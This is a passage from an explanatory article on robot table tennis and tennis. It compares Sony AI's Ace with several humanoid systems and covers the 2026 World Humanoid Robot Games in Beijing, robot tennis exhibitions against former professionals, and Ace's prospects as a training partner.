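Robots also need to be more reliable in factories than in table tennis. Ace can miss some shots and still win, because its opponents miss too. A sorting robot that handled one item a second with 99% success would make 36 mistakes an hour. Shanghang Zhang, whose team at Peking University helped win a robot table tennis tournament in 2026, told the Beijing News that homes and factories are more open and complex than a match. In her view, robots still have to become more reliable and better at handling unfamiliar situations before they can work there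 for long periods.

### Humanoids that play table tennis

Several teams have taught commercial general-purpose humanoid robots to play table tennis. These robots have to move their legs and keep their balance while they hit the ball, so this work tests whether the skill can carry over to a body not designed for the sport.

*HITTER* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid with 29 joints. Nine cameras around the room tracked a ball covered in reflective tape. A physics-based planner predicted where the ball would cross an imaginary plane at the end of the table and calculated how the racket should meet it. A learned policy then moved the body, guided by only two human examples, a forehand and a backhand.

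The researchers threw 26 balls to the robot, and it returned 24. It also kept up a 106-shot rally with a person, which shows good balance and consistency, but the person was not playing to win. Opponents had to avoid very short balls because the robot could not reach them, and a person had to serve. The planner ignored spin, and the robot pushed the ball back with a flat racket.

The robot was also slow by professional standards. Its stroke normally took 0.86 seconds from the command to the hit, while top players average 0.66 seconds between the opponent's shot and their own. It could be faster when necessary, returning some smashes within 0.42 seconds.

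The PACE researchers, based at Purdue University, used a neural network for more of the task. Their policy turned recent ball positions directly into arm and leg movements, helped by a second network that predicted the highest point of the ball's bounce. Without that prediction, the policy made almost no successful returns in training, but with it the simulated robot returned about 94% of a mix of long and short serves, stepping forwards or backwards as needed.

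The real robot, a 1.2-metre-tall Booster T1, did much worse. Of the 31 balls a machine launched at it, it hit 29 but returned only 19 (61%). The researchers attribute part of this drop to the ankles, which the simulator did not model accurately. Small errors at the ankle grow larger by the time they reach the paddle. Ace's base does not sway like this, which is one reason good results with a fixed arm may be hard to repeat with a walking robot.

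Another project, *SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), tried to do without cameras around the table. The team put two cameras on a humanoid robot, one to track the ball and one pointed down at seven printed markers on the table, which the robot used to calculate its own position. It was the first humanoid to play consecutive table tennis shots outdoors, and it could smash and crouch for low balls.

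This is the clearest progress towards robots that can work outside an instrumented room, but it meant using a slower camera. The camera that follows the ball takes 60 pictures a second, less than a third as many as Ace's conventional cameras, so a ball moving at 20 metres per second would travel 33 centimetres between pictures. The system's physics model also did not include spin, and the robot still needed markers on the table.

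By October 2026, a humanoid robot, the G1 in *From Hitter to Player*, was winning whole games against a recreational player. It took 63% of the points in its three wins. Ace won almost the same share against much stronger opponents, professional women. The G1 relied on external tracking to locate the ball and its opponent, and its model of the ball ignored spin.

That project's tactical network is separate from the one that controls the strokes, so another robot could in principle use the same tactics with its own way of hitting the ball. A slower or less accurate robot might need different tactics, however, and the researchers tested the two-part system on only one kind of robot.

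| System | Body | Ball tracking | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | Custom arm on a sliding base | Twelve cameras around the court | Won 17 of 24 matches against professionals in 2026 |
| HITTER | Unitree G1 | Nine external cameras | 106-shot rally with a person |
| PACE | Booster T1 | Fifteen external cameras | Returned 19 of 31 balls from a machine |
| SMASH | Unitree G1 | Cameras on the robot | Consecutive shots outdoors |
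| *From Hitter to Player* | Unitree G1 | External ball tracker | Won three games against a recreational player |

None of the humanoids in the table comes close to Ace. Three of the four results do not come from competitive play against people, and the fourth involves only one amateur. Even DeepMind's amateur-level arm has a better record than any of them.

### The Beijing games

In August 2026, table tennis became an official event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Zhang counted 12 teams, while the Beijing News reported 16. All the teams used the same robot, AgiBot's Expedition A3, which is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 55 kilograms, so the results depended mainly on software. A joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0 against Luo's team from Hong Kong, which had developed SMASH.

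The robots used external motion-capture cameras instead of their own. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), ten cameras followed the ball, eight of them overhead and two near the net. Luo's team had designed its system to work without external cameras but connected it to them for the competition because they gave more precise information about position and spin. Shanghang Zhang said that sharing cameras also made the contest fairer, since the teams' own vision systems varied widely in quality.

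The organisers adapted the rules to what the robots could do. Cao told the Beijing News that the rules discouraged frequent short balls, partly to keep the matches from becoming dull. The robots still had to serve for themselves, and one team cut a groove in the hitting hand to hold the ball, much as Ace uses a cup. Some robots hardly moved their legs. Luo said his team's robot moved more, but its play was unstable.

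At the opening ceremony, an A3 exchanged 20 shots with Ding Ning, a Chinese Olympic champion. Luo said she was feeding the robot balls to keep the rally going, although some went much further to the side than those it had trained on. It surprised him by taking large steps to reach them. The exchange showed that the robot could handle some unfamiliar shots from a cooperative partner, but not how it would do if Ding were trying to beat it.

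The most interesting result for other robots may be that Shanghang Zhang's team moved its software from an arm to a humanoid before the games. The team began in 2024 with an arm on a rail, a design broadly like Ace's, and started the move in April 2026. Zhang said it took only about ten days. If so, the parts of the software that track the ball and predict its path may depend little on the robot's body. But the game stayed the same, and the team had until August to improve the robot's play, so moving from table tennis to factory work could take far longer.

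### Tennis against former professionals

The Beijing games also included tennis between a humanoid and Zheng Jie, a former champion. The robot, from the Chinese company Galbot, used a system called LATENT, developed with Tsinghua University. Its developers started with incomplete recordings of human tennis movements, such as forehands and sideways steps. They then used reinforcement learning in simulation to correct and combine these movements.

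Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes the robot exchanging forehands and backhands with Zheng and returning some of her slices. After she hit a high, looping ball and made the robot run from side to side, it fell on its back, then got up within seconds. Huxiu reports that the robot also played three rallies of more than 20 exchanges each.

Global Times billed the event as the world's first singles match between a person and a robot, and compared it with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. This comparison is much weaker than Sony's, because Lee was still one of the world's best players and AlphaGo beat him in a match with a clear result. Global Times gives no score for the tennis, and Huxiu calls it an exhibition. The robot's recovery from a fall may matter more outside sport than its strokes, because any humanoid that works on its feet will sometimes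 lose its balance.

A month later, at the Billie Jean King Cup Finals in Shenzhen, the retired professional Wang Qiang played against a two-legged robot with wheels for feet. Xinhua's *当机器人站上网球场* (2026) reports that two local companies built it in little more than two months. It could hit flat drives, topspin and high lobs. One of its developers said it had put real pressure on Wang, but called it only the first step of a long march. He expected mass production to take another eight to ten months.

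### Ace as a training partner

Practice with top players may be the most realistic early use for Ace. After losing to it, Hirano told Sony AI that she had never seen adult players use table tennis machines, because the machines were so far below human level. She thought Ace was good enough for top players to practise with, and that some would want to if their training centres had one.

Ace has advantages over a machine that only launches balls. It responds to the player's shots, does not get tired and makes few mistakes in a steady rally. A coach could also choose the aim and spin of its shots instead of leaving them to sampling, for example to give a player an hour of backspin to one side of the table. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, suggests using a robot like Ace this way to work on a particular weakness.

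Ace would be a less useful practice partner for other parts of the game. Professionals face heavier spin than Ace can produce, and must read opponents whose movements reveal more about the coming shot than Ace's do. A player who practised with Ace too often might get better at reading the ball but neglect the opponent's cues before the hit.

Ace would also be hard to install in a training centre, which would need its custom arm, twelve carefully aligned cameras and enough space to keep players out of the robot's reach. Simpler robots may find customers first. Chinese companies already sell specialised tennis training robots abroad, according to *Chinese AI tennis robots serve up new growth opportunities* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Sony AI does not seem to have announced a training version of Ace or any use of its technology outside table tennis, which fits Stone's comparison of the project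 with the Apollo programme.

Ace's value as a training partner would be fairly easy to test. One group of professionals could replace some of their usual practice with sessions against Ace, while a similar group trained as before. Researchers would then compare how well the two groups played against people, since those who trained with Ace might only learn how to beat the robot.
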